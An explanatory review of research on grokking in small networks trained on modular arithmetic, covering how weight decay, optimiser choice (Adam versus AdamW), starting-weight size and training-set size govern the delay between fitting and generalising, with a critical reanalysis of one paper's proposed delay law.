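# Weight decay and delayed generalisation: uniform representations, critical decay values and the training set

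## Delayed generalisation and weight decay: the background

Delayed generalisation, widely known as grokking, occurs when a neural network's accuracy on unseen examples stays low and rises only long after the network has learned to answer every training example correctly. Researchers often attribute this late rise to weight decay, a long-established technique that pulls every weight towards zero at each training step. Most of the evidence comes from small networks learning a single arithmetic task.

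### Modular addition

In modular addition, the input is a pair of whole numbers (a, b), each between 0 and p − 1, and the correct answer is a + b modulo p, the remainder after dividing the sum by p. With p = 97, the pair (20, 30) gives 50, while (60, 50) gives 13, because 110 exceeds 97 by 13. There are 97 × 97 = 9,409 pairs, few enough that an experimenter can train a network on some of them and test it on all the others. The training fraction is the share of pairs used for training. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, set it at 20%, giving 1,882 training pairs and 7,527 test pairs. In one of their runs, the network had fitted the training pairs by step 1,000 but did not pass 99% accuracy on the test pairs until step 33,000. The whole run of 400,000 steps took about ten minutes on a laptop's graphics processor, which partly explains the task's popularity.

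### The experiments of 2022

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named this pattern "grokking" in *Grokking*. They trained a small two-layer transformer (the type of network behind language models), with about 400,000 parameters, to fill in the blanks of operation tables. Some tables covered arithmetic modulo 97, and others covered the group S5, whose elements are the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. For each run, they trained the network on a random selection of entries and tested it on the rest.

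The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol rather than as digits, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 and 6 are neighbours. Power and colleagues point out that, under these conditions, addition modulo p − 1 and multiplication of the non-zero numbers modulo p are the same task up to a renaming of the symbols. A network must therefore learn any order among the numbers from the training equations.

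The best-known curve in "Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets" shows division modulo 97 with half the table in the training set. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, but test accuracy took nearly a million steps to reach that level. This run used no weight decay. Most of the paper's other experiments used a decay coefficient λ of 1 and a learning rate η of 0.001, and stopped at 100,000 steps.

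Power and colleagues compared weight decay with other changes to training on the S5 product, including noise, smaller batches and different learning rates. Decay more than halved the number of examples a network needed to generalise, compared with most of the alternatives. The comparison covered one table and a fixed number of training steps. It supports the claim that decay strongly aids generalisation, but doesn't show that decay causes the delay or ends it. They also tried pulling the weights back towards their starting values instead of zero. That helped too, though less, and they concluded that a preference for near-zero weights explains only part of the benefit.

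The training fraction mattered just as much. On the same S5 table, at fractions of around 25 to 30%, removing 1% of the training data lengthened the median time to generalisation by 40 to 50%, so five such cuts would multiply it by between five and eight. The time to fit the training set hardly changed, staying between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With plenty of data, the two accuracy curves rose more or less together. One operation, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, never generalised within the step limit, even with 95% of the table in the training set.

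### Two ways to be right on the training set

A memorising solution is a set of weights that gives the right answers on the training examples without encoding the rule behind them. It works like a lookup table that has an entry for 60 + 50 but none for 61 + 50 if that sum was not in the training set. These networks have ample capacity to store such a table. Power and colleagues replaced the correct answers in up to 3,000 training equations with wrong ones taken from other equations, and the networks still reached 100% training accuracy.

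A generalising solution encodes the rule, so it also answers unseen examples correctly. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains one such solution for modular addition by comparing it to a clock, where the hour after 12 is 1. The numbers 0 to 96 are spaced evenly around a circle, about 3.71 degrees apart. Adding b means turning by b places, so sums above 96 wrap around automatically. For example, 60 is at 222.7 degrees and 50 is at 185.6 degrees. Together they make 408.2 degrees, which is one full turn plus 48.2 degrees, the position of 13.

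Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, found a version of this method inside a trained network. They used a one-layer transformer, p = 113 and a training fraction of 30%. The network placed each number on several circles at once. On the circle with frequency k, the number a lies at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p, and the network represents it by the cosine and sine of that angle. According to their analysis, the middle layers then combine the two inputs by the school identity

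cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and its counterpart for the sine. The last step gives every candidate answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the correct answer.

One circle would be enough in principle, but the margin would be tiny, because at frequency 1 the correct answer scores 1 and the answer next to it scores 0.998. The network of Nanda and colleagues relied on five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and its neighbour about −2, since the waves all peak at the correct answer and largely cancel elsewhere. Deleting any one of the five from the network's output considerably raised the loss (the measure of error that training reduces), while deleting everything except the five lowered it.

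The circle is a good guide to how these networks store numbers, but rotation is a simplification of how they add them. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) examines networks trained with p = 59 and agrees that the numbers lie on circles. It reports that in most designs the first layer adds the two points as vectors instead of adding their angles, so the results fill a disc. The sum of two such vectors points along the line halfway between them, which still carries the information about a + b, but its length depends on how far apart a and b are. In networks that receive the two inputs side by side, the first layer keeps both angles separate, and the combined positions form a torus, the surface of a ring.

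### Weight norm, embedding, kernel regime

The weight norm is the square root of the sum of all squared weights. It measures the overall size of the weights. Weight decay pushes it down.

An embedding is the vector by which a network represents an input symbol. In the network of Nanda and colleagues, each of the 113 numbers had an embedding with 128 entries, which started out random and were trained along with all the other weights. The numbers "lie on a circle" in the sense that their embeddings do when projected onto the right pair of directions in the 128-dimensional space. Power and colleagues had already seen a circular order in 2022 in the corresponding vectors of the output layer, and it was clearer in networks trained with weight decay.

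The kernel regime takes longer to explain. It is a phase of training in which the network's features stay almost fixed and it behaves like a linear model. A feature here is a sensitivity: how much the output for a given input would change if one particular weight moved slightly. Write θ for the weights, θ₀ for their starting values and f for the output. As long as the sensitivities ∇f hardly change,

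f(θ; x) ≈ f(θ₀; x) + ∇f(θ₀; x) · (θ − θ₀).

Training in this phase can only reweight features already present at random initialisation. The prediction for a new pair amounts to a weighted sum of its similarities to the training pairs, where the function that measures similarity, the kernel, is set before training begins.

A fixed kernel is a poor basis for modular addition. Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, proved that such a kernel can fit a two-layer network's training set perfectly, but cannot generalise unless that set contains at least a constant fraction of all possible examples, however large p becomes. This is because the symbols are interchangeable before training, so nothing in a fixed kernel makes 5 closer to 6 than to 80. Networks that leave the kernel regime and keep their largest weight small can generalise from a fraction that shrinks as p grows, roughly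 in proportion to 1/p^(1/3) when the task is to pick the right answer. In the paper's experiments, the kernel barely changed until the network had fitted the training pairs, then changed drastically.

Several theories, which *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) reviews, accordingly treat delayed generalisation as a late exit from the kernel regime. Weight decay complicates this account a little, because it moves every weight from the first step. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) shows that the network can still stay in the kernel regime. It proves that, for networks with large starting weights and small decay, the weight norm can shrink a great deal while the proportions among the weights barely change. The network keeps acting like a kernel model until the norm has fallen far enough, and then changes sharply.

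### Coupled and decoupled decay

Let w be a single weight and g its gradient, the rate at which the loss rises as w increases. Plain gradient descent replaces w by w − ηg at each step. Coupled weight decay adds a penalty to the loss, λ/2 times the square of the weight norm, and the gradient of that penalty is λw. The update becomes

w ← w − η(g + λw).

Decoupled weight decay leaves the loss alone and shrinks the weight directly:

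w ← (1 − ηλ)w − ηg.

Multiplying out the first line gives the second, so the distinction makes no difference for plain gradient descent. It does matter for Adam, which many of these experiments use. Adam keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient, and moves the weight by −ηm/(√v + ε), where the tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. Every weight therefore takes steps of roughly similar size, whether its gradients are large or small.

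Under coupled decay, the term λw enters both of Adam's averages, m and v, and Adam rescales it along with the gradient. Take two weights of equal size, one with typical gradients of 10 and the other with typical gradients of 0.1. Adam divides the decay term by about 10 for the first weight and about 0.1 for the second, so the first decays about a hundred times more slowly. Under decoupled decay, m and v contain only the gradient, and both weights shrink by the same factor, 1 − ηλ. In *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) proved that for optimisers which rescale weights unequally, no choice of coefficient makes the two rules agree. They proposed AdamW, a version of Adam with decoupled decay.

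Coupled decay with Adam and AdamW differ most when delayed generalisation happens, after the network has fitted its training set and the gradients have become small. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) notes that multiplying Adam's whole input by a constant hardly changes its update. If the gradient g is negligible, the input under coupled decay is just λw. Adam divides λw by its typical size, so λ cancels and the weight moves towards zero by about η per step whether λ is 1 or 0.1, provided λw is still well above ε. Under coupled decay, λ therefore matters through its ratio to the gradient, while under AdamW it sets a rate of shrinkage that does not depend on the gradient.

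The two rules are easy to confuse because the software library PyTorch calls the setting "weight_decay" in both optimisers. In *Adam* it adds the coupled term unless the user changes a separate option, and in *AdamW* it multiplies the weight by 1 − ηλ. In Loshchilov and Hutter's formula, λ is a rate per step, without the factor η, so a value of 1, the usual choice in grokking experiments, would erase every weight at each step.

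With the PyTorch convention, t steps of decoupled decay alone multiply a weight by (1 − ηλ)^t, which is approximately e^(−ηλt). For η = 0.001 and λ = 1, the weight loses a thousandth of its value per step and halves in about 693 steps. With λ = 0.1, it halves in about 6,930 steps. The decay time, 1/(ηλ), is the number of steps in which the weight falls to about 37% of its value, which is 1,000 in the first case and 10,000 in the second. In real training, the gradient keeps adding to the weights while decay shrinks them. *How to set AdamW's weight decay* (Wang and Aitchison, 2024) showed that under AdamW each weight is in effect a moving average of its recent updates, and that the decay time is the number of steps over which the average runs. Any part of a weight that the gradient stops renewing therefore fades out within a few decay times.

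Decay time is a better basis than λ for comparing experiments, but the comparison must also account for the optimiser. Nanda and colleagues used AdamW with η = 0.001 and λ = 1, which gives a decay time of 1,000 steps. Lyu and colleagues used plain gradient descent with η = 0.002 and λ = 0.0001, which gives a decay time of five million steps, and their network also generalised. The optimiser accounts for much of this difference. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports a direct test at p = 97, with η = 0.001 and λ = 1 throughout. All five AdamW runs generalised, but none of the five runs with stochastic gradient descent even fitted the training set. Stochastic gradient descent does not rescale gradients, so its steps were much weaker, and decay drove the weights almost to zero before the network could learn.

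Researchers still disagree about how much of the late change is due to weight decay. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) calls its role "somewhat debated", and *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports delayed generalisation without decay, with a weight norm that rose throughout. There are three separate questions here: what weight decay does to a network that already answers every training example correctly; how much decay such a network needs, and how much it can take before it stops learning; and how the size and arrangement of the training set change the answers to the first two.

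## What happens between fitting and generalising

Once a network fits its training examples closely, the gradient of its loss becomes small, but weight decay keeps pushing every weight toward zero. The loss gradient does not oppose this push in directions that leave the training predictions unchanged. Training can therefore have a fast phase, in which the loss dominates and the network fits its examples, and a slow phase, in which decay moves the weights among the many settings that fit. Accuracy on unseen examples can stay low throughout the first phase and rise only during the second.

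### Learning addition from one sum

*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) illustrates the two phases with a model that has only two weights. The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and must learn addition from a single training example, 1 + 1 = 2. Every pair of weights with w₁ + w₂ = 2 fits that example, but only (1, 1) gives the correct sum for every pair of numbers.

The weights start at (−1, 1). Because the two inputs in the example are equal, the gradient of the loss always changes both weights by the same amount. Adding 1 to each gives (0, 2), which fits the example, and the model gets close to this point in about ten steps. It has then memorised its one sum but gives 4 for 1 + 2, because it multiplies the first number by 0 and the second by 2.

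The difference between the weights was 2 at the start and is still about 2, because the training example doesn't affect it. Only decay does, by removing the same small fraction of the difference at every step. After a few hundred steps the weights are close to (1, 1), and the model can add. Of all the pairs that fit the example, (1, 1) has the lowest weight norm.

Decay also slightly reduces the sum of the weights, so the model stops a little short of (1, 1). With the penalty in Musat's example, λ times the squared norm, each weight settles at 2/(2 + λ). That is 0.995 for λ = 0.01 and 0.909 for λ = 0.2, the weakest and strongest decay in the example. Weaker decay gives a more accurate final model but takes longer to reach it.

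### The calculation for many weights

Linear regression with more weights than training examples works in the same way. Let φ(x) be a list of m fixed features of the input x, and let θ be the m weights, so that the prediction is θ · φ(x). With n training examples, n smaller than m, the loss including coupled decay is

(1/2n) Σ (θ · φ(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + (λ/2)‖θ‖².

The gradient of the first term is always a weighted sum of the n vectors φ(x₁), …, φ(xₙ). The data can therefore move θ only within the space that these vectors span. Write θ as the sum of a part θ∥ inside that space and a part θ⊥ at right angles to it. Since θ⊥ · φ(xᵢ) = 0 for every training example, θ⊥ has no effect on the training predictions and the data have no effect on θ⊥. Only decay acts on θ⊥, so after s steps

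θ⊥(s) = (1 − ηλ)^s θ⊥(0) ≈ e^(−ηλs) θ⊥(0).

The part inside the span moves much faster. Along a direction in which the loss has curvature h, the distance to the final value is multiplied by 1 − η(h + λ) at each step. If h = 1 and λ = 0.001, this distance shrinks about a thousand times as fast as θ⊥.

A new input usually has features that lie partly outside the span, so θ⊥ does affect its prediction. What it adds is left over from the random starting weights. Reducing this part a hundredfold requires e^(−ηλs) = 0.01, which gives

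s = ln(100)/(ηλ) ≈ 4.6/(ηλ).

At η = 0.001 and λ = 1, θ⊥ takes 4,605 steps, or 4.6 decay times, to shrink a hundredfold. At λ = 0.1 it takes about 46,000 steps. The squared error that θ⊥ causes falls twice as fast because it depends on the square of θ⊥. A hundredfold drop in that error therefore takes about 2,300 steps at λ = 1. The time needed to reach a given size grows with the logarithm of the starting size, so starting with weights ten times larger adds only 2.3 decay times.

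Weight decay takes θ⊥ to zero whatever the true rule is. This helps when the rule has little or no component in those directions, as in Musat's example, where the correct weights are equal. If the rule needs a large θ⊥, the model will not learn it, because the training examples contain no information about θ⊥ and decay only shrinks it.

### Bounds for linear models

Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, turned this reasoning into a proof that covers all the stages: an early fit, a long period of poor generalisation and a small final test error. They assume squared loss, plain gradient descent with a small learning rate, and bounded, fixed features. The labels must be a noiseless linear function of those features. The model needs enough examples for the final solution to generalise, and enough additional features for the random starting weights to cause the earlier poor generalisation.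 λ must also be small.

Under these conditions, the upper bound on the time to fit does not depend on λ, while the lower bound on the time to generalise is proportional to 1/(ηλ), so a small enough λ can make the gap arbitrarily long. In their standard experiment, Xu and colleagues used 100 examples, 1,000 features, η = 1 and λ = 0.0001. With these values, their formula implies that the test loss cannot fall below 0.01 before about step 12,000. The upper bound on the time to fit is about 1,500 steps, if the one quantity in it that depends on the random data takes its typical value. The measured times followed the predicted dependence on λ and on the starting weights.

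The proof by Xu and colleagues relies on noise-free labels. Their method fails when no setting of the weights reproduces the labels exactly, and they warn that arbitrarily small decay may then prevent generalisation altogether. They observed the delay in experiments of this kind but have no theorem for it.

Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, extends the linear calculation to momentum. With momentum, the optimiser keeps a velocity v and updates it by v ← βv − η × gradient, then adds v to the weights. A steady push builds up in the velocity until it is 1/(1 − β) times as strong as a single push. Coupled decay builds up in this way because it is part of the gradient, and decoupled decay does not. The slow phase therefore lasts in proportion to

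(1 − β)/(ηλ) with coupled decay, and 1/(ηλ) with decoupled decay.

At β = 0.95 the difference is about twentyfold. In a simulation with η = 0.05 and λ = 0.002, Kim measured shrinkage of 0.00208 per step under coupled decay and 0.00010 under decoupled decay. The exact result requires fixed features, squared loss, weak decay and updates computed from the whole training set. It does not cover Adam, so it does not justify applying the factor of 1 − β to the usual transformer experiments.

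Kim also divides the directions that leave the training predictions unchanged into those that alter predictions for new inputs and those that alter no predictions. In the simulated model, which has 60 weights, the training set constrains 8 directions, another 12 affect only the predictions for new inputs, and the remaining 40 affect no predictions. Decay shrinks the 12 and the 40 at the same rate, but of these only the 12 affect the test error. A falling weight norm is therefore an imperfect measure of progress towards generalisation, since much of the fall may come from directions that affect no predictions.

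Intervening on the 12 directions tests the mechanism more directly than comparing training runs. Well after the model had fitted its examples, Kim multiplied the component along these directions (and the matching part of the velocity) by a factor c, then resumed training. The training predictions changed only by rounding error. The time at which the component fell below a fixed threshold shifted by 480 × ln c steps, exactly as the theory predicts, so making the component ten times larger delayed it by about 1,100 steps. In this model, at least, the leftover component determines the delay in generalisation.

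Even here, the test error can drop below its final value and then rise towards it, because the solution that decay favours is not always the best one for new inputs. The exponential describes a smooth decline in error, so explaining a sudden jump in accuracy would require a further argument about how far the correct answer leads the others, which Kim leaves open.

### Networks and curved sets of solutions

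A neural network's predictions are not linear in its weights, so the weights that fit the training set form a curved surface, and the split of θ into two parts holds only locally, at each point of that surface. Some directions run along the surface and leave the training predictions unchanged to first order, while others lead off it. The decay pull, −λθ, generally has a component of each kind. If decay moves the weights slightly off the surface, the loss gradient pushes them back, but it does not resist movement along the surface.

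Musat proves that, close to the surface, the gradient of the loss is almost exactly perpendicular to it, and this picture depends on that result. The loss can hold the weights near the surface but hardly moves them along it. Decay then moves the weights in the direction that reduces the norm fastest while preserving the fit.

*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* proves that the two phases join up. For very small λ, the weights first follow the path they would have taken without decay, until they reach a fit. They then drift along the surface according to

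dθ/dτ = −P(θ) θ, with τ = ηλ × (number of steps).

P(θ) keeps only the component that runs along the surface at θ. In linear regression P is the same everywhere, and the solution is the exponential derived above. In a network P changes as θ moves, so the drift can alter the features. The learning rate and the decay coefficient appear only in τ, which is time measured in units of the decay time. In this limit, halving λ therefore doubles the number of steps in the whole slow phase, however complicated the path.

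Both theorems treat training as continuous movement, which corresponds to a very small learning rate, and let λ go to zero. They require a smooth network and a surface without singular points. Musat assumes squared loss and at least as many weights as training outputs, and starts the analysis at a perfect fit. The *Framework* theorem allows other smooth losses, but only if training without decay would settle at finite weights.

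This last condition excludes the usual setup for modular addition, in which the network chooses among p answers and trains on cross-entropy, a loss based on the probability it gives to the correct one. Once every training answer is correct, larger weights make the probabilities more extreme and reduce the loss further, so no finite weights give zero loss. The loss therefore keeps changing the weights after the network has fitted the training set, and decay is no longer the only systematic influence on them. Decay may not be necessary for the delay, since *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) describes a model in which the delay persists without it.

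When a model is trained to recover a table with missing entries, the drift does change what it has learned. The *Framework* experiment used a 20 × 20 table built from three independent patterns, and trained on half of its entries. The model could use more than three patterns. By time 1 (learning rate times steps), it had fitted the known entries, but it used too many patterns and predicted the missing entries badly. The surplus patterns began to fade from about time 100, and by about time 10,000 the model had settled on the original table. With λ = 0.001, the decay time on this scale is 1,000.

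Musat isolated the slow phase in modular addition by removing the fast one. The simulation used a two-layer network, with p = 37 and 70% of the pairs for training. At every step it set the second layer to an exact solution for the training set, so the training loss was zero throughout. Only the first layer drifted, with a decay time of 1,000 steps. Test accuracy stayed at chance for the first 500 steps and reached 100% after about 2,000. The delay therefore doesn't depend on the fit being completed gradually. But the simulation imposes the theory's approximation, so it cannot show how closely ordinary training follows that approximation. Musat checked this separately in small networks trained normally, where the updates agreed best with the predicted direction while test performance was rising.

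These results concern the path of the weights. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* notes that its theorem does not by itself imply any improvement on unseen data, which depends on whether a low-norm fit also generalises well. Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent*, address this link for a broad class of smooth networks with squared loss. They divide the test error into three parts, due to the choice of training data, an imperfect fit, and variation in the learned function between training points. Generalisation comes late when the fit becomes good before this variation has shrunk. Their conditions require the network to stay near a good fit for long enough, and the variation to respond suitably when decay shrinks the weights. Unlike the two limit theorems, the analysis allows finite λ and η, but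 it gives upper bounds on the error instead of an exact path.

### Large starting weights

Lyu and colleagues do cover classification, under different assumptions. Their networks are smooth, and homogeneous in the sense that multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^L for some fixed L. The starting weights are a large factor α times a fixed set of weights, chosen so that the initial output is zero, and the weight decay λ becomes small as α grows. The features available at the start must also separate the training examples.

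The analysis in this case turns on the overall size of the weights. Early in training they stay close to αe^(−λt) times the fixed set, where t is the learning rate times the number of steps. While the factor αe^(−λt) is large, a minute change in the proportions among the weights alters the output enough to fit the training set, and the network stays in the kernel regime. Once the factor has fallen to about 1, minute changes no longer suffice. Setting αe^(−λt) = 1 gives t = (ln α)/λ, or

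(ln α)/(ηλ) steps.

For α = 100 this is again 4.6 decay times, because weight decay again has to shrink random starting weights by a factor of 100. In linear regression the shrinkage itself removes the error, but here it ends the kernel regime and allows the features to change.

Lyu and colleagues also bound how long the change takes. For any small fraction c, if α is large enough, the network still behaves like the kernel solution at time (1 − c)(ln α)/λ. By time (1 + c)(ln α)/λ, it is close to a network that satisfies the conditions for the largest margin between right and wrong answers at a given weight norm. The change therefore takes up a vanishing share of the waiting time as α grows. The smooth exponential in the linear model does not give a comparable result on how sharp the change is.

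In the modular-addition run, with a decay time of five million steps, the network fitted the training set within a million steps and generalised at around ten million, or two decay times. Larger starting weights and weaker decay both delayed generalisation, as the theory predicts. The network used ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs), so it does not meet the theorem's smoothness assumption, and the run supports the theorem only by analogy.

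The later solution can generalise worse than the early one. Lyu and colleagues constructed a classification task in which test accuracy reached 100% with the early kernel solution, then dropped suddenly as the network moved to the later one. They call this "misgrokking". Decay therefore explains when the network changes, but whether the change is an improvement depends on how well the low-norm solution matches the task.

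### How well the delay law fits

*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* proposes a formula for the delay in real networks. If V is the squared weight norm, and decay shrinks it exponentially between fitting and generalising, then

delay ∝ (1/(ηλ)) × ln(V at fitting / V after generalising).

The derivation assumes that the network is approximately linear near a fit and that the loss gradient vanishes there. The test used a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97, with half of the pairs for training, AdamW and η = 0.001. The paper reports ten runs with different random seeds for each value of λ, and all forty runs between λ = 0.1 and λ = 1.0 generalised. (Most runs outside that range failed.)

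| λ | Steps from start to 99% test accuracy | λ × these steps | Delay after fitting | λ × delay | Corrected delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12,700 | 1,270 | 12,100 | 1,210 | 625 |
| 0.3 | 4,900 | 1,470 | 4,200 | 1,260 | 530 |
| 0.5 | 3,150 | 1,575 | 2,150 | 1,070 | 447 |
| 1.0 | 2,100 | 2,100 | 990 | 990 | 434 |

The corrected delay is λ times the delay, divided by the logarithm of the norm ratio. This value should be constant if the law is right. The delays are approximate because they were worked back from the averages for the other quantities.

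The time to generalise, counted from the first step, does not scale as 1/λ. A tenfold increase in λ shortens it only sixfold, and λ times the number of steps rises from 1,270 to 2,100. Much of this discrepancy comes from including the time to fit, which decay does not shorten. The paper's regression line has a slope of 1,182 and, with a constant of about 890 steps, passes within roughly 3% of all four averages. That constant is close to the 800 steps that fitting took in most runs of a companion experiment at λ = 1.0.

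When the fitting time is excluded, λ times the delay varies between 990 and 1,260, so the 1/λ law is a fair approximation over this tenfold range of λ. The paper attributes the remaining variation to the norm ratio, but correcting for that ratio increases the spread. The corrected delay falls from 625 to 434, a factor of 1.44, whereas the largest uncorrected product is 1.27 times the smallest. The gap of 191 is about four times its standard error, too large to attribute to differences between seeds.

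The paper describes stronger decay as compressing the norm ratio, but in its data the ratio rises from about 7 at λ = 0.1 to about 10 at λ = 1.0. The logarithm is therefore larger at stronger decay, and dividing by it pushes the corrected values further apart. The correction may fail because, as in Kim's linear model, the total norm includes directions that don't affect predictions, so its logarithm may poorly reflect the part that does.

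The size of the corrected delay is more encouraging than its drift. Decay alone multiplies V, a squared norm, by (1 − ηλ)² per step, so V shrinks by a fraction of about 2ηλ. The corrected delay should then be 1/(2η) = 500, and the four measured values lie on either side of that. At λ = 1.0, V shrank by 0.0014 per step, more slowly than the 0.002 expected from decay alone, as one would expect if gradients were still rebuilding some of the weights. The *Delay Law* paper concludes instead that AdamW speeds up the contraction, because it compares 0.0014 with ηλ = 0.001, which is the decay rate of the weights rather than of their squared norm.

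A second experiment varied the modulus from 53 to 127 at λ = 1.0. The predicted and measured delays had a correlation of 0.91 over 49 runs, which supports some role for the norm ratio. But the formula understated the change. It predicted a fall from 1,679 to 1,004 steps, while the average measured delay fell from 2,086 to 585.

Generalisation time departs much further from the law when the learning rate changes. At λ = 1, lowering η from 0.002 to 0.0001 should have made generalisation take 20 times as long. It took about 120 times as long, going from 840 steps to 100,350, and one of the five runs at the lowest rate did not generalise. Between η = 0.001 and η = 0.0001, the product of η and the number of steps rose from 1.76 to 10.04. The logarithm alone could explain that increase only if the norm ratio grew from about 10 to several hundred thousand. The paper suggests that the norm at fitting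 may depend on η and that the last stage of generalisation may lengthen, but it doesn't isolate either effect. For AdamW, these data support approximate scaling with 1/λ over a tenfold range, but they don't support a general law in 1/(ηλ).

### The same delay with fixed and changing features

Even if the delay scaled exactly as 1/(ηλ), we could not tell from this whether a network's features had changed. The linear models have such a delay, and their features are fixed. Xu and colleagues also demonstrated it in a two-layer network with a fixed random first layer, where only the output weights were trained. The network was trained to fit a single ReLU unit, and weaker decay lengthened the delay just as in linear regression. The slow-drift equation for smooth networks has the same dependence on ηλ, but there the features can change freely.

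Evidence from elsewhere gives good reasons to think that features do change in modular addition. It includes the proof by Mohamadi and colleagues that fixed kernels need a constant fraction of all pairs, and measurements inside the network. Kim's own modular-addition experiment shows why such measurements are needed. It used p = 17, 158 of the 289 pairs for training, squared loss and gradient descent with momentum, and covered 27 combinations of η, λ and β. In the runs that reached 90% test accuracy, the time taken to reach it was almost exactly proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ), with a slope of 1.01 on logarithmic axes. All the runs shared one training split and one set of starting weights, so the result doesn't show how the scaling varies with either.

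The timing of this network's generalisation resembles a linear model's, but its features appear to change during training. In the run that Kim examined more closely, the excess test loss shrank by 0.00045 per step late in training, compared with the 0.00060 predicted for a linear model. At step 2,000, Kim had also recorded which weight directions left the training predictions unchanged but affected those for unseen pairs. If the features had stayed fixed, the weights along those directions would have shrunk at the predicted rate. Instead, they shrank several times more slowly than the test loss, which indicates that the relevant directions had rotated as the network learned new features.

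## Why a low-norm solution may generalise

The drift towards a low norm helps generalisation only if the low-norm solutions that fit the training set also encode the rule. The "misgrokking" task of Lyu and colleagues shows that they do not always do so. There are good arguments that they do for modular addition, but these arguments do not all use the same norm, and a solution can be small in one norm while growing in another.

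### Circuit efficiency

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), Varma, Shah and colleagues compare solutions by the weight norm each requires. They use "circuit" for any mechanism inside a network that turns inputs into scores for the candidate answers, and call one circuit more efficient than another if it produces equally large scores with a smaller norm. On their account, a network first acquires a memorising circuit, which is quick to learn. A generalising circuit develops more slowly but is more efficient, so weight decay gradually shifts the network towards it.

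This shift can continue after the network has fitted its training set, because larger scores still lower the cross-entropy. The loss therefore pushes the weights up while decay pushes them down, and the sum of the loss and the decay penalty is lower if the scores come from the circuit that can produce them with a smaller weight norm.

Varma and colleagues work this out for a model with two fixed lookup tables. Both give the right answers on the training set, but only one is right elsewhere. Training adjusts their strengths, w_gen and w_mem, and the training loss depends only on the sum of the two. In a network with κ layers and no biases, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^κ. A circuit with norm P at strength 1 therefore has norm w^(1/κ) P at strength w, and decay penalises

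w_gen^(2/κ) P_gen² + w_mem^(2/κ) P_mem².

If κ is below 2, the cheapest way to reach a given total strength is a mixture in the proportion

w_gen / w_mem = (P_mem / P_gen)^(2κ/(2 − κ)).

Their simulation used κ = 1.2, which gives an exponent of 3. The memorising table needed twice the parameter norm of the generalising table to produce the same output, so the generalising table should end up 2³ = 8 times as strong. If κ is 2 or more, only the generalising table remains.

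In the simulation by Varma and colleagues, generalisation came late when the generalising table needed a smaller weight norm than the other table but was slower to learn. When it needed the larger norm, the test loss never fell. When both tables were equally quick to learn, the test loss fell together with the training loss. The simulation confirms that differences in norm and speed are enough to produce the delay, but it cannot show that real networks contain two such circuits, because the tables were built in by hand.

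### The critical dataset size

A network that generalises should need less norm than one that memorises. The lowest norm at which a network can reach a given score on D training examples cannot fall when an example is added, since any network that fits D + 1 examples also fits the original D. A network that already encodes the rule gets the new example right without changing, whereas a memorising network will usually get it wrong and need more norm to correct it.

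Suppose, for illustration, that every memorised example adds the same amount c to the squared norm, while the generalising circuit has a fixed squared norm G. At equal scores the two have the same cross-entropy, so their total losses differ only in the decay term:

loss of memorising − loss of generalising = (λ/2)(cD − G).

The difference is zero at the critical dataset size, D = G/c. Below that size, memorising has the smaller penalty, and above it generalising does. Because λ multiplies the whole difference, it affects how strongly decay favours the solution with the smaller penalty, but not which solution that is. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted that the critical size would not depend on λ, as long as there is some decay. Changing λ also changes the scores at which training settles, so the prediction assumes that the two norms grow in proportion as scores rise.

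They tested the premise about the norm each solution needs with one-layer transformers at p = 113. They isolated memorising by training on random answers, which leave no rule to learn, and isolated generalising by using training sets so large that more than 95% of the size of the network's scores came from the cosine terms of the circle method. For a given score, the norm of the memorising networks rose with the number of examples, while that of the generalising networks stayed flat. The results varied considerably between random seeds, perhaps because networks settle on different frequencies and some sets of frequencies need a larger norm than others.

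### Losing the rule, or learning part of it

If memorising needs a smaller weight norm than the rule does below the critical dataset size, a network that has learned the rule should lose it when most of its training data are removed. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 pairs, then continued training on subsets of between 390 and 1,494 pairs. On the smallest subsets, training accuracy stayed at 100% while test accuracy fell to almost zero. They named this "ungrokking". The drop was sharp and came at practically the same subset size for every λ they tried. The same was true of most of the other arithmetic and permutation tasks they tested.

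Near the critical size, the two circuits need about the same weight norm, and a network might end up with a mixture of both. To look for such mixtures, Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks from random starting weights, with between 1,500 and 2,050 training pairs. At least six finished with partial generalisation, such as 83% test accuracy. Others paused before generalising fully. One network with 1,532 pairs stayed near 55% for ten million steps before rising to 100%, so some of the six might also have learned the full rule with more time. The two-table model is little help here because it allows a lasting mixture only when κ is below 2, and a transformer multiplies more than two layers of weights together.

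The critical size also depended on where training started. Networks that had first learned the rule reached about 70% test accuracy with 800 to 1,000 pairs, whereas a network starting from random weights needed about 2,000 to match this. Varma and colleagues call the critical size an "oversimplified concept" for this reason. In the small-subset runs, the networks that started with the rule also ended with a lower training loss than those that started from random weights. Training from random weights had therefore missed a better solution, and comparing the weight norms that different solutions need is not enough to predict such failures.

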